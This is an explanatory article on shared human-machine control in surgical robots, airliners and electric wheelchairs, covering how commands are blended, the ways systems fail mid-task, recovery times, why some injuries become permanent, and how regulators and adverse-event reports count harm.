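# When shared control fails mid-task in surgery, aviation and electric wheelchairs

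## Shared control in operating rooms, cockpits and wheelchairs

In shared control, a person and a machine steer the same device at the same time. A surgeon guides a saw while a robotic arm resists any movement outside the planned cut. A pilot pulls back on the stick while flight software holds the wing below the angle at which it would stall. A wheelchair user pushes the joystick forward while a computer steers the chair around a doorpost. A mid-task failure is a loss or error of the machine's function during the operation, flight or drive. In all three settings, such a failure can kill or permanently injure someone before anyone corrects it.

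Devices vary widely in how much of their motion is controlled by the machine rather than the operator. Many devices called robots control almost none of it, and accident records rarely separate these from the rest.

### Sharing and trading

The basic distinction between shared and traded control comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated submersibles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In shared control, the operator and the computer are active at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. The term "shared control" is a few years older. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace it to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where software observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the robot's movement to suit. Much of that early work concerned robots in space, where signal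 delays made direct control impractical.

An autopilot is a familiar example of trading control. The pilot switches it on, supervises it, and flies by hand again when it disconnects or malfunctions. Resuming full control after the machine fails or disconnects is called a takeover. Under shared control, the person's hands are already on the controls when something goes wrong, but engineers still dispute whether this is safer than trading control.

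By the 2010s the term "shared control" had spread so widely that Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found little agreement on what it covered. They proposed a strict definition, under which the human and the robot must work on the same task at the same time, in one continuous loop of perceiving and acting. Each of them must also be able, "under ideal circumstances", to do the task alone. This definition rules out traded control, in which the human and the robot take turns, and warning buzzers, which only inform. It also excludes software that stabilises an aircraft faster than any human can react, because the pilot could not do that work if the computer stopped.

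Cimolino and Graham (2022), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, define shared control less strictly. Under their definition, a human and an AI agent share control when both act on the same system in real time through a common interface, and software combines their two commands into one. Neither has to be able to do the job alone. Cimolino and Graham used this definition to survey 55 systems, including video games, cars, nine mobility aids and eight surgical devices. They interpret "AI agent" broadly. Micron, a handheld surgical instrument, qualifies because it has a filter that removes the surgeon's hand tremor.

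The survey's criteria for timing are also broad. It includes Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which drives the car along the highway while the driver supervises, and which Abbink and colleagues would count as trading. Cimolino and Graham classify 13 of the 55 systems as selecting either the person's command or the machine's at a given moment, without combining them. Under the 1978 wording, that looks much more like trading than sharing, although the machine can take over without the person offering control.

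### How two commands become one

Where both commands do count, something has to settle how much each one counts. That rule is the arbitration, and the machine's contribution to the motion under it is the assistance. The simplest version is a weighted average, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe as a common formulation:

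u = (1 − a) × human command + a × machine command

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0, the person has full control, and at a = 1, the machine does. The commands can be speeds, forces or positions.

Suppose a wheelchair gives the machine's command a weight (*a*) of 0.7 and the user's command a weight of 0.3. The user pushes the joystick for 1.0 m/s, but the chair's sensors detect an obstacle ahead, so the machine's command is 0. The chair slows to 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 m/s, and if neither command changes, it will still reach the obstacle.

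The same arithmetic describes failures. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the machine's command is also 1.0 and the chair drives into it at full speed. A worse case is a fault that holds the machine's command at 1.0 when the user lets go of the joystick, which sets the human command to 0. The chair continues at 0.7 m/s. Pulling the stick back to command 1.0 m/s in reverse only slows it to 0.4 m/s, still forwards. To stop it with the joystick, the user would have to command about 2.3 m/s in reverse, which is beyond the chair's limit of 1.0 m/s. A real chair would have an off switch and should have a separate circuit that cuts the motors. In general, though, blending gives the machine's mistakes the same weight that protects users from their own.

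Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that raise the machine's weight as the software becomes more confident about what the user intends, or that change it with the distance to obstacles. This makes sense in normal use, but it adds a way to fail, because a wrong estimate of intent then alters both the machine's command and its authority. Hagenow and colleagues found blending of this kind in 32 of 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, second only to optimisation methods, which appeared in 41.

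The formula leaves out what the person can feel. Abbink and colleagues distinguish input mixing, where software blends the commands between the control and the motors, from haptic shared control, where the machine pushes on the same handle or wheel the person holds. In haptic shared control, the person feels the machine's contribution as a force and can push against it. Input mixing hides that contribution unless the designers add other feedback, so the person may first notice a fault when the device moves wrongly.

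### What the person and the machine each do

In a teleoperated surgical robot such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves joystick-like controls, and a computer moves the instruments inside the patient to match. The computer scales the movement down, by up to 5:1 according to *Robotic invasion of operation theatre and associated anaesthetic issues*, so that five millimetres of hand movement become one at the instrument. It also filters out hand tremor faster than 6 Hz while letting slow, deliberate motion through. *Microsurgery Robots* gives a surgeon's typical tremor as about 182 micrometres, while some procedures require an accuracy of 25 micrometres.

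The machine makes no other decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears these devices for sale, tells patients on its page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that such a device "is not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. As Abbink and colleagues noted, the da Vinci gave surgeons no sense of touch in 2018. The da Vinci 5 has since added optional instruments that Intuitive says let surgeons feel subtle forces.

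Stryker's Mako, which surgeons use to replace knees and hips, takes a larger part. Before the operation, the surgeon plans the cuts on a model of the bone made from a CT scan. During the operation, the surgeon holds the robotic arm and moves the saw by hand. The arm follows within the planned region and pushes back at the edge. *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance* describes the system as counteracting the movement or stopping the saw blade. This edge is a virtual boundary, a software limit that resists or blocks a surgical tool when it leaves a planned region. In the formula, a is near 0 in the middle of the cut and climbs steeply at the boundary, and the quantities are forces. Because the boundary exists only in the computer's coordinates, it protects the right tissue only while the CT model lines up with the patient's actual bone. For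 this reason, the regulatory record reproduced in Innolitics' *Mako Total Knee Application* limits the system to procedures where the surgeon can locate rigid bone relative to the model.

Other bone-cutting robots divide the same job differently. The Navio, a handheld tool, lets the surgeon's hand move freely but restricts the cutting burr. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools using 3D detection* describes it as slowing the burr or blocking it entirely at the boundary. ROBODOC and its successor TSolution One mill the bone autonomously, following a plan the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon watches and can abort. *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* distinguishes autonomous cutting from haptic control and boundary control. An injury report that mentions only "a robot" in a joint replacement doesn't identify which type of control was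 in use.

An airliner's pilots and computers both share and trade control within a single flight. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to flight computers, which move the control surfaces. Their software includes envelope protection, which limits or overrides pilot inputs to keep the aircraft within safe speed, angle and load. It has no effect for most of a flight. But if the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the stick fully back to clear high ground, the nose rises and the wing meets the air at an increasingly steep angle. Before the wing stalls, the computers stop increasing the angle and hold it there, however hard the pilot pulls. The pilot and the software are then steering together. Because the software relies on sensor readings, a false reading can make it respond to a danger that does not exist. When the crew engages the autopilot, control is traded instead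 of shared. Abbink and colleagues name aviation as one of the best-known applications of traded control.

A standard powered wheelchair is much simpler. The controller converts the joystick angle into a speed for each drive motor, smooths the acceleration, and gradually stops the chair when the stick returns to the centre. It does not sense its surroundings or follow a planned route. Some models add a gyroscope that corrects drift on a side slope. Most chairs generate no command of their own to blend with the user's, so a is 0.

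Push-assist devices add a motor to a manual wheelchair. In one common design, sensors in the handrims measure each push and motors in the wheels add to it. If the user pushes with 20 newtons and the motor adds 30, the wheel receives 50. The user and the motor act jointly, but the weighted average does not describe this, because the user's push counts in full and the motor's force is a multiple of it. Other add-on motors keep propelling the chair by themselves after the push ends, until the user signals them to stop. Meanwhile, the user steers and brakes by hand.

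All nine mobility aids that Cimolino and Graham surveyed help their users avoid collisions, mostly for people who find a joystick, a head control or a breath-operated switch hard to manage. In one wheelchair, a planner computes a smooth path clear of obstacles, and the chair follows the average of the planner's command and the user's (a = 0.5 in the formula). Another chair's software instead models what the user is trying to do, then picks the command it estimates the user would find most agreeable within limits on collision and jerkiness. Cimolino and Graham observe that this second design gives the machine more authority than the person, on the assumption that the person will err. Designers of surgical systems assume nearly the reverse, that the surgeon has the best available judgement but an imprecise hand.

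### The hard cases

The table puts the conditions of the strict definition to each machine, along with a few close relatives.

| Machine | Could the person do the task alone? | Could the machine? | Do both shape the motion at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot with tremor filter | Yes, less steadily | No | Yes, slightly |
| Bone saw with virtual boundary | Yes, with an ordinary saw | In principle; other robots do | Yes, at the boundary |
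| Robot that mills bone to a plan | Yes, with hand tools | Yes, under supervision | No |
| Airliner with envelope protection | Yes | Not the protection software by itself | Yes, near the limits |
| Airliner on autopilot | Yes | Yes, for most of a flight | No |
| Software stabilising an unstable aircraft | No | No, it has no destination | Yes |
| Standard joystick wheelchair | Yes | No | Barely or not at all |
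| Push-assist wheelchair | Often, over shorter distances | No | Yes, during a push |
| Wheelchair that steers around obstacles | Depends on the user | Often, where its sensors work | Yes, if it blends commands |

Taken literally, the strict definition covers the bone saw and, for some users, the obstacle-avoiding wheelchair. Abbink and colleagues interpret it more loosely, counting remote manipulators and intelligent wheelchairs as shared control because these support people beyond their physical limitations. This requires a very broad reading of the words "under ideal circumstances". A person who cannot steer safely without help might manage in some ideal setting, but a tremor filter cannot perform an operation in any setting.

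Stabilising software is a clearer example of what the strict reading leaves out. Some military aircraft are unstable by design and stay in the air only because computers correct them many times a second. The pilot and the software both act on the aircraft throughout, but they do different jobs, and the pilot cannot do the computer's. Leaving such systems out is reasonable in a theory of cooperation but would make little sense in a study of failures, because people are least able to respond when a machine fails at work that nobody can take over.

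The broad definition has the opposite problem of including too much. If a filter that removes a surgeon's tremor counts as a partner, it is hard to say why the circuit that smooths a joystick wheelchair's acceleration should not. Every device with a computer between the hand and the motor would then share control. The two do differ, I would say in degree, because the tremor filter discards part of the hand's actual movement based on a built-in assumption about what the surgeon meant to do.

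From here on, shared control means that a person and a machine act on the same task at the same time and that both inputs shape the motion. This definition keeps Sheridan and Verplank's requirement that both act at the same time, but not their requirement that each could do the task alone. Stabilising software and envelope protection therefore count as shared control. Autopilots, robots that mill bone under supervision, and wheelchairs that switch between the user's command and their own count as traded control. A teleoperated robot with a tremor filter involves only slight shared control, and an ordinary joystick wheelchair involves almost none.

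Those last two machines matter most for reading injury data because they are so common. When a report describes harm during robotic surgery, the device was probably one that copied the surgeon's hand, and the fault may have had nothing to do with arbitration. Most FDA reports about these devices concern malfunctions such as broken components and image problems, generally without injury, and an instrument tip can snap whether or not a filter has smoothed its path. Likewise, a joystick chair that lurches forward because of a controller fault is evidence about motors and electronics. It also shows what unintended movement, meaning motion the user did not command, can do to a person in a wheelchair. That applies to chairs with obstacle avoidance too, since they have the same motors and occupants, but it doesn't show how often the obstacle avoidance itself fails. Aviation records need to be sorted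 instead by whether the crew was flying with the software or supervising it when the trouble began.

### How autonomous the machines are in 2026

Surgeons still control most surgical robots in use by hand. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They placed 42 of them (86%) at Level 1 of a five-level scale, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously. Four reached Level 2, where the robot performs preprogrammed actions for a specific task, and three reached Level 3, where it generates a plan for the individual patient. These are counts of robot models, not operations, but Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, likewise describe most robotic surgery as remote manipulation entirely under the surgeon's control.

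The level numbers call for some caution because papers use different scales for much the same machines. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon supervises, at Level 3, but Gumbs and colleagues put robotic bone milling of that sort at Level 4. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0. A robot's level also doesn't indicate how it shares control. The seven robots that Lee and colleagues place above Level 1 include neither the da Vinci, which follows the surgeon's hand, nor the Mako, which can physically oppose it. One of the Level 2 devices, the handheld TMINI for knee surgery, automatically compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, which makes it a clearer case of shared control than most of the robots at lower or higher levels.

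Airliners are far more automated in daily use. The autopilot flies most of a typical flight and can land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports, but two pilots still supervise it and take over when it disconnects.

Most powered wheelchairs are still controlled by a joystick, and the user does all the steering. Sensor kits that slow or stop a chair near obstacles are on sale, and a few airports run chairs that drive themselves along mapped routes, but designs that continuously blend the user's steering with the machine's are found mainly in research. That research is active. Assistive robots of all kinds were the largest application in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, with 49 of its 195 papers. However, the trials are small. Across the whole survey, the median study with more than two participants had ten.

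## How a failure becomes lasting injury

Engineers have separate terms for the steps that lead from a defect in a machine to an injury. A fault is the defect, such as worn insulation on a wire in a wheelchair's joystick, and it may have no effect for months. A failure occurs when the machine stops doing what it should. In this example, the bare wire touches another and the controller receives a forward command that nobody gave. A hazard is a situation that can injure someone, such as the chair rolling towards a flight of steps. The same failure would create almost no hazard in an empty gymnasium. Harm is the injury that may result from a hazard.

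Regulators define these terms a little differently. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the 2024 system safety guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures. A mistake by a pilot, a mechanic or a designer is an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. A latent failure is one that nobody detects and no alarm announces when it occurs. For medical devices, the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or to "otherwise perform as intended", and bases the intended performance on the device's labelling and marketing. Neither regulator's definition depends on what the user wanted the machine to do at that moment.

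### Five kinds of mid-task failure

If the machine stops, the effect depends on which part of it stops. In the wheelchair that gives the machine's command a weight of 0.7, the user regains full control if the software fails and that weight drops to 0. If the machine's command drops to 0 but keeps its weight, the chair moves at only 30% of the speed the user asks for, which could happen halfway across a road. In a push-assist chair, the danger is rolling backwards on a slope. A manual chair and rider weighing 100 kg need about 50 newtons to stay still on a 1-in-20 ramp. If the user supplies 20 newtons and the motor 30, the chair rolls backwards when the motor fails unless the user can supply the missing 30.

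In the clearest form of unintended movement, the machine keeps moving after the person has withdrawn the command. The person usually notices at once, and the difficulty is finding a control that still works.

A machine can act on false data even when its motors and software work correctly. If someone knocks the marker that a robotic bone saw uses to locate the patient's knee, the computer's map of the bone may shift by four millimetres, along with the virtual boundary that limits the saw. The arm then lets the saw cut where it should resist, and resists a surgeon who tries to cut in the right place. This kind of assistance applies the most force when it opposes the user, so bad data can make it push hardest against someone who is correct.

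Abrupt handbacks are most familiar from traded control, as when an autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to work out what the aircraft is doing before they can fly it. In shared control, an abrupt handback can leave a person pushing against a force that is no longer there. When a surgeon pushes against a virtual boundary with 30 newtons, the robot arm pushes back with 30. If the boundary vanishes, nothing opposes the surgeon's push, and the saw jumps toward the area the boundary was meant to keep it out of.

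Finally, a machine can work as designed and still misinterpret what the user is trying to do. A wheelchair user steers at a table in order to park under it, and the software detects an obstacle and turns the chair away. This is a nuisance in a dining room, but it is more serious when the user is swerving towards a gap between parked cars to get out of the road. No component has failed, so in the FAA's terms this is a development error, a mistake in the requirements. The FDA's reporting rules are wider, covering deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed through poor design, labelling or even user error.

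One event can involve several of these kinds of failure in sequence. For example, a blocked sensor feeds false data to the software, which detects that the sensors disagree, switches itself off and abruptly hands control back to the crew. Classifying such events by their first cause gives different statistics from classifying them by their last stage.

### Where stopping is safe

The usual remedy for a malfunctioning machine is to put it in a safe state, where a failure causes no further harm. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works for robots in nuclear plants and similar places. A monitor compares the robot's behaviour with its requirements and, if they diverge, can move the robot into a safe state until someone resolves the problem. Designers also define a fallback task for each job,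 which either recovers from the failure or puts the robot in a state where it can do no damage.

The same white paper recommends keeping people away from a robot until its developers have shown that it cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures. That rule is sensible for a machine behind a concrete wall, but a surgical robot has to touch its patient, and wheelchairs and airliners carry people. Distance cannot protect these people, so their safety depends much more on the machine having a safe state to enter when something fails.

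An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in. The nearest equivalent in certification is continued safe flight and landing, and the FAA's guidance normally treats any failure that prevents it as catastrophic. Staying safe after a failure may therefore take hours and requires working controls and a capable crew throughout. Individual functions can still be safe to switch off, such as an autopilot when the pilots know the aircraft's condition and have time to steady it.

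Whether a surgical robot should freeze when control fails depends on what its instruments are holding. An arm clear of the patient can stop where it is. A gripper that freezes shut on the bowel keeps squeezing it, but one closed on a bleeding vessel is better left shut. Breathing also moves the patient's tissue against a frozen instrument. Staff then have to free the instruments and withdraw them by hand, and the surgeon has to finish the operation by another method. Holding, releasing and retracting are each right at some moments of an operation and dangerous at others, and the controller usually has no way to detect which is right at the time.

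Standing still on level ground is close to an ideal safe state for an electric wheelchair, except on a level crossing. The brakes on most electric chairs lock when the power fails, which protects a user on a slope but traps one on the rails. In *The dynamics of electric powered wheelchair sideways tips and falls*, Erickson, Hosseini and colleagues (2016) used a chair that weighed 133 kg and a crash dummy of about 78 kg. A passer-by would have to find the brake release levers before pushing that combined 211 kg off the rails. Stopping can also cause the injury. Erickson and colleagues note that riders without a belt may fall out when a chair stops or jolts unexpectedly, even though it stays upright. Making the emergency stop harsher to protect people from kerbs makes that fall more likely.

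### The time available

If no automatic safe state is within reach, somebody has to intervene, and the intervention succeeds only if

detection + decision + action + machine response < recovery time

Recovery time runs from the start of the failure to the point where nothing can prevent the harm. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, decision is choosing what to do, and action is moving the hand or pressing the switch. Machine response is what the machine then does, such as braking or levelling out.

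The cases below are hypothetical. In each one the machine is heading for something at constant speed, so recovery time is distance divided by speed. Stopping uses up part of that time. The wheelchair is assumed to brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.69 m to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 0.42 seconds. The robot arm stops within the distance it would cover in 0.05 seconds at full speed. The aircraft pulls up with half a g beyond normal gravity and loses about 310 feet in doing so, which it would otherwise descend in 3.1 seconds.

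| Illustration | Speed | Distance | Recovery time | Used by stopping | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair approaching a kerb | 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) | 1 m | 0.6 s | 0.42 s | 0.18 s |
| Tool tip approaching an artery | 20 mm/s | 5 mm | 0.25 s | 0.05 s | 0.20 s |
| Aircraft descending towards flat ground | 6,000 ft/min (100 ft/s) | 1,000 ft | 10 s | 3.1 s | 6.9 s |

People need about a fifth of a second to begin responding to a signal they are waiting for, and much longer when the event is a surprise. Under these assumptions, nobody can be expected to react in time to save the chair or the artery. A monitor inside the robot might stop the arm in time. If it checks the arm's motion every hundredth of a second, the tip travels little more than a millimetre before it stops. But this works only if the monitor has good data. If it reads the same faulty position sensor as the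 controller, it won't detect the fault.

The pilots' 6.9 seconds seem long compared with these figures, but only if the aircraft responds to the controls. If software is still pushing the nose down, pulling on the controls may not be enough. The crew must then identify the responsible system and disconnect it within the same 6.9 seconds. At 30,000 feet, the same rate of descent would leave five minutes. Recovery time depends on the situation as much as on the failure, so a component's data sheet cannot list a single recovery time.

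In this example, halving the speed from 6 to 3 km/h gives the user more than five times as long to respond. At 3 km/h, the wheelchair takes 1.2 seconds to reach the kerb and needs 0.21 seconds of that for braking, so the user has about one second instead of 0.18. Erickson and colleagues tested speeds up to about 5.4 km/h and found that kerb height and angle of approach affected whether the chair tipped once it went over the edge, but speed did not. These results suggest that the main benefit of driving slowly near a kerb is the extra time to avoid going over.

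Designers can also use the stopping distance to decide where to place a software barrier. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest placing it far enough from a physical barrier that a robot moving at its maximum speed can react and brake before reaching the physical one. For a wheelchair at 6 km/h and a user who takes one second to respond, that distance is about 2.4 metres, of which 1.67 metres is covered while the user reacts and 0.69 metres while the chair brakes. Many pavements are narrower than that, so a chair that kept this distance from every kerb could not use them.

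Latent failures can cause injury even when there is ample time to recover, because nobody detects them. The shifted bone map may be wrong for twenty minutes before the saw reaches the bone, but the surgeon has no reason to correct it without knowing about the error. A latent failure can also go unnoticed until something else fails. If a backup system fails unnoticed, the flight continues normally until the main system fails too. Until September 2024, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airliner design in which such a pair of failures could be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed this by requiring manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations in new designs.

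### Why some injuries do not heal

Missing the deadline injures the person, but most injuries heal. Skin wounds close, and a broken wrist usually mends within a couple of months. Whether an injury is permanent depends largely on which tissue it reaches and how long that tissue goes without blood.

The spinal cord heals badly because its nerve fibres barely regrow. When a fall crushes a vertebra into the cord, it damages the fibres that carry signals between the brain and the body below the injury. Swelling and poor circulation kill more cells over the following hours and days, and scar tissue and substances in the fibres' fatty insulation obstruct regrowth. People with incomplete injuries often regain some movement or feeling, largely through fibres that survived.

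The brain likewise replaces few of the nerve cells it loses. Rehabilitation helps because other regions can take over some of the lost work, but a severe blow can leave lasting damage to memory, speech or movement. Erickson and colleagues measured how hard a wheelchair rider's head strikes the ground. They drove a chair carrying a dummy off kerbs 30 to 41 cm high, built a matching computer model, and simulated 54 drives over kerbs of 20 to 40 cm, half with a seat belt. They scored each impact on the head injury criterion, which is calculated from how sharply the head accelerates and for how long. Scores above 1,000 suggest severe injury. The average was 610 without a belt and 29 with one, and several of the falls without a belt scored above 1,000.

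These kerbs were higher than most street kerbs, and the dummy could not put out a hand. Erickson and colleagues call the results a worst case, but many users of electric chairs cannot brace themselves either. An operator steered the chair, which had no fault, over the edge by remote control. The results are still relevant to any drive off a kerb, whatever the cause, and they mean that a lap belt can affect the outcome more than anything in the steering software.

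Nerves outside the brain and spinal cord regrow at roughly a millimetre a day if the ends still meet. A nerve damaged near the shoulder may have to grow 700 mm to reach the small muscles of the hand, which takes nearly two years. Muscles without a nerve supply waste away, and after about a year to eighteen months they often cannot use the nerve when it grows back, so the hand may stay weak even if a surgeon repairs the nerve perfectly.

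An injury that cuts off blood supply sets a second deadline, because tissue dies unless the flow is restored in time. Brain cells start to die within minutes, while the muscles of an arm or leg can last about six hours. The body replaces dead tissue with scar, if at all. If a robot damages an artery during surgery and the surgeon notices, the tools to clamp and repair it are at hand. But if nobody notices a misplaced clip or a small burn, it can keep blood from reaching tissue after the patient has left the operating theatre.

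Surgeons can usually repair a hip fracture, but in frail older people the decline that follows is often permanent. They lose muscle during days in bed and cannot easily rebuild it, and their risk of pneumonia and blood clots rises. Roughly a fifth to a third of older patients die within a year, though many were already ill before the fall. Others never walk as well again. Long-term wheelchair users often have thin bones because their legs carry little weight, so even a slow fall can break a hip. A person who could stand just long enough to move from chair to bed may lose that ability and no longer be able to live alone.

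### What the official categories record

Analysts need this medical detail because the records do not mark permanent injuries as such. The US rules for medical devices come closest to doing so. The FDA counts an injury as serious if it is life-threatening, if it causes "permanent impairment of a body function or permanent damage to a body structure", or if it needs treatment to prevent such an outcome. Permanent means "irreversible", and trivial damage does not count.

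The definition of serious injury mentions permanence, but a total of serious injuries also includes people who nearly died and recovered, and people whose surgeon repaired the damage in time. Individual reports can be more precise, because the FDA's current rules require an importer to state the outcome, and permanent disability is a separate entry from life-threatening injury. Any count of permanent harm has to use these outcomes, but the person who fills in the form may not yet know whether an injury will last.

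Manufacturers and importers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities must report only deaths and serious injuries. Wheelchair users who live independently have no duty to report, so the FDA may learn of an accident at home only if the manufacturer or importer hears of it.

Aviation takes its definition of serious injury from Annex 13 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel. The annex's current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), took effect in November 2024. In the wording that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reproduces, an injury is serious if it "requires hospitalisation for more than 48 hours", starting within seven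 days of the injury. Fractures also qualify, except simple fractures of fingers, toes or nose, as do deep cuts that damage nerves, muscles or tendons, injuries to internal organs, serious burns, and exposure to infection or radiation. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch gives a nearly identical list in its *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004).

This list doesn't include permanence as a criterion. A broken wrist that heals in six weeks counts as a serious injury, while a stretched nerve that leaves a hand permanently weak may not, if the passenger had no cut or fracture and spent only one night in hospital. Investigators can, however, apply the list within days instead of waiting a year to see who recovers.

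To certify an aircraft design, engineers list the failure conditions it could suffer before any accident happens. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Engineers classify each condition by severity, and each class has a limit on how often a condition may occur. The last column of the table illustrates these limits for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 75,000 hours over their lifetime.

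| FAA class | Worst effect on passengers | Limit per flight hour | Expected events in the whole fleet, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion | 0.075 |

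The limits apply separately to each of an airliner's many failure conditions. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be.

These classes also don't distinguish permanent injuries from temporary ones. A failure counts as hazardous whether it would kill one passenger, paralyse one passenger or break a few passengers' legs. When the classes became law in 2024, Canada's regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and the need to match the European definitions.

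Under this scheme, the severity of a failure depends partly on how the crew responds. The FAA tells manufacturers to consider warning cues, the action the crew must take and the crew's ability to detect the fault. A manufacturer that overestimates how quickly and correctly pilots will respond can therefore put a failure in a milder class, where it is allowed to be a hundred times more likely.

The other feature concerns software that misreads its user. A random breakdown has a rate, but a mistaken requirement is present in every aircraft from the first day and takes effect whenever the right circumstances arise. The FAA addresses such mistakes through development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, checking and testing that becomes stricter as the possible consequences become worse. This is reasonable, since the FAA acknowledges that nobody can test every state of a complex system,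 but it means that the probability targets largely don't cover this one of the five kinds of failure.

### The argument and its main objection

The case that mid-task failures can cause permanent harm has four premises:

1. Machines sometimes fail during an operation, a flight or a drive.
2. Some of those failures put a person in danger, with no safe state within reach.
3. In some of those dangerous failures, detection, decision, action and machine response together take longer than the recovery time.
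4. Some of the injuries that follow destroy tissue or abilities that the person never regains.

It follows that some mid-task failures cause permanent injury before anyone can prevent it. The words "of those" are essential because each premise must be true of cases that the previous one picked out. If the second premise were only that some failures are dangerous, and the third only that some dangerous situations develop too fast, the fast ones might all be caused by potholes and gusts of wind rather than by control failures.

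The first premise is hardly in dispute, since FAA design rules require manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight. The other premises rest on the reasoning about safe states, calculations of recovery time and the biology of healing. These make the conclusion very plausible, but only accident records can show that all four conditions have occurred together in one event.

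Most failures injure nobody, but even a small fraction can cause many lasting injuries when a device is widely used. Suppose, for illustration, that a wheelchair's controls fail once in 1,000 hours of use, that one failure in ten is dangerous, that one dangerous failure in twenty is too fast to correct, and that one of those in fifty causes a permanent injury. Only one failure in 10,000 would then cause a permanent injury. If a million people each used such a chair for two hours a day, these failures would still permanently injure 73 people a year.

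A failure that hurts nobody is also evidence about the ones that do. A wheelchair that surges forward in a hallway may have the same fault as one that surges forward beside a canal. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), reproduces a note that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". The FDA's requirement to report some harmless malfunctions reflects the same thinking.

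The objection does apply to careless uses of that idea. Some failures are harmless by luck, others by design. A motor that cuts out and brings the chair gently to rest has failed safely, and adding a thousand such events to a list of near misses would make the chair look more dangerous than it is. It helps to ask what the same failure would have done in the worst place where people ordinarily use the device. The argument also does not show that people would be safer without the machine. A system that permanently injures 73 people a year may prevent far more injuries than that, and a count of its failures does not include the injuries it prevents.

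The multiplication also assumes that failures happen at random moments, and shared control gives a reason to doubt this. Virtual boundaries and envelope protection act only near the limits they guard, so if either stops working earlier, there is no immediate effect and nobody notices. The person discovers the loss on reaching the limit, when the artery or the stall is already close and there is the least time to recover.

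## Surgical robots: failures during operations and the injuries reported

The most comprehensive count of failures in robotic surgery dates from 2016, when Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues published *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. A July 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still relies on it. The count covers adverse event reports, which are filed with a regulator when a device may have caused or contributed to a death, an injury or a malfunction.

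Alemzadeh and colleagues wrote software that searched 2.9 million reports in the FDA's public database for events involving surgical robots, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 events from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths (1.4%), 1,391 injuries (13.1%) and 8,061 malfunctions (75.9%). The other 1,028 had a different label or none. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in those years, so there were roughly six reports per 1,000 operations. From 2007 onwards, deaths and injuries together stayed close to 83.4 per 100,000 operations.

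Nearly all of these operations used the da Vinci, which shares control only slightly, so the figures show how often its instruments and electronics fail but reveal very little about arbitration. The figures are also old. Surgeons performed over 3.1 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, more than US surgeons performed in all 14 years of the count.

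The table lists the main types of malfunction. A report can appear in more than one row. Conversion means finishing the operation without the robot.

| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Filed as injury | Filed as death | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 | 18 |
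| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 | 145 |

Later papers often give 8.6% as the figure for unintended operation because the study's abstract does. In the full results, however, 8.6% is the share of those 1,078 events in which the team converted the procedure to another surgical method.

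The malfunctions that injured patients most often were not the ones that stopped operations. Arcing led to an injury in about one report in six but rarely ended the robotic part of the operation, while system errors led to an injury in about one report in 23 but made teams switch to non-robotic surgery in more than 60%. Teams interrupted the operation in 10.4% of all 10,624 events. They restarted the robot in 3.1%, switched to non-robotic surgery in 7.3% and postponed the operation in 2.5%, and in some events they did more than one of these. Staff discovered 1,019 of the malfunctions before the operation began, so those were not mid-task failures.

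### What the team does when the robot stops

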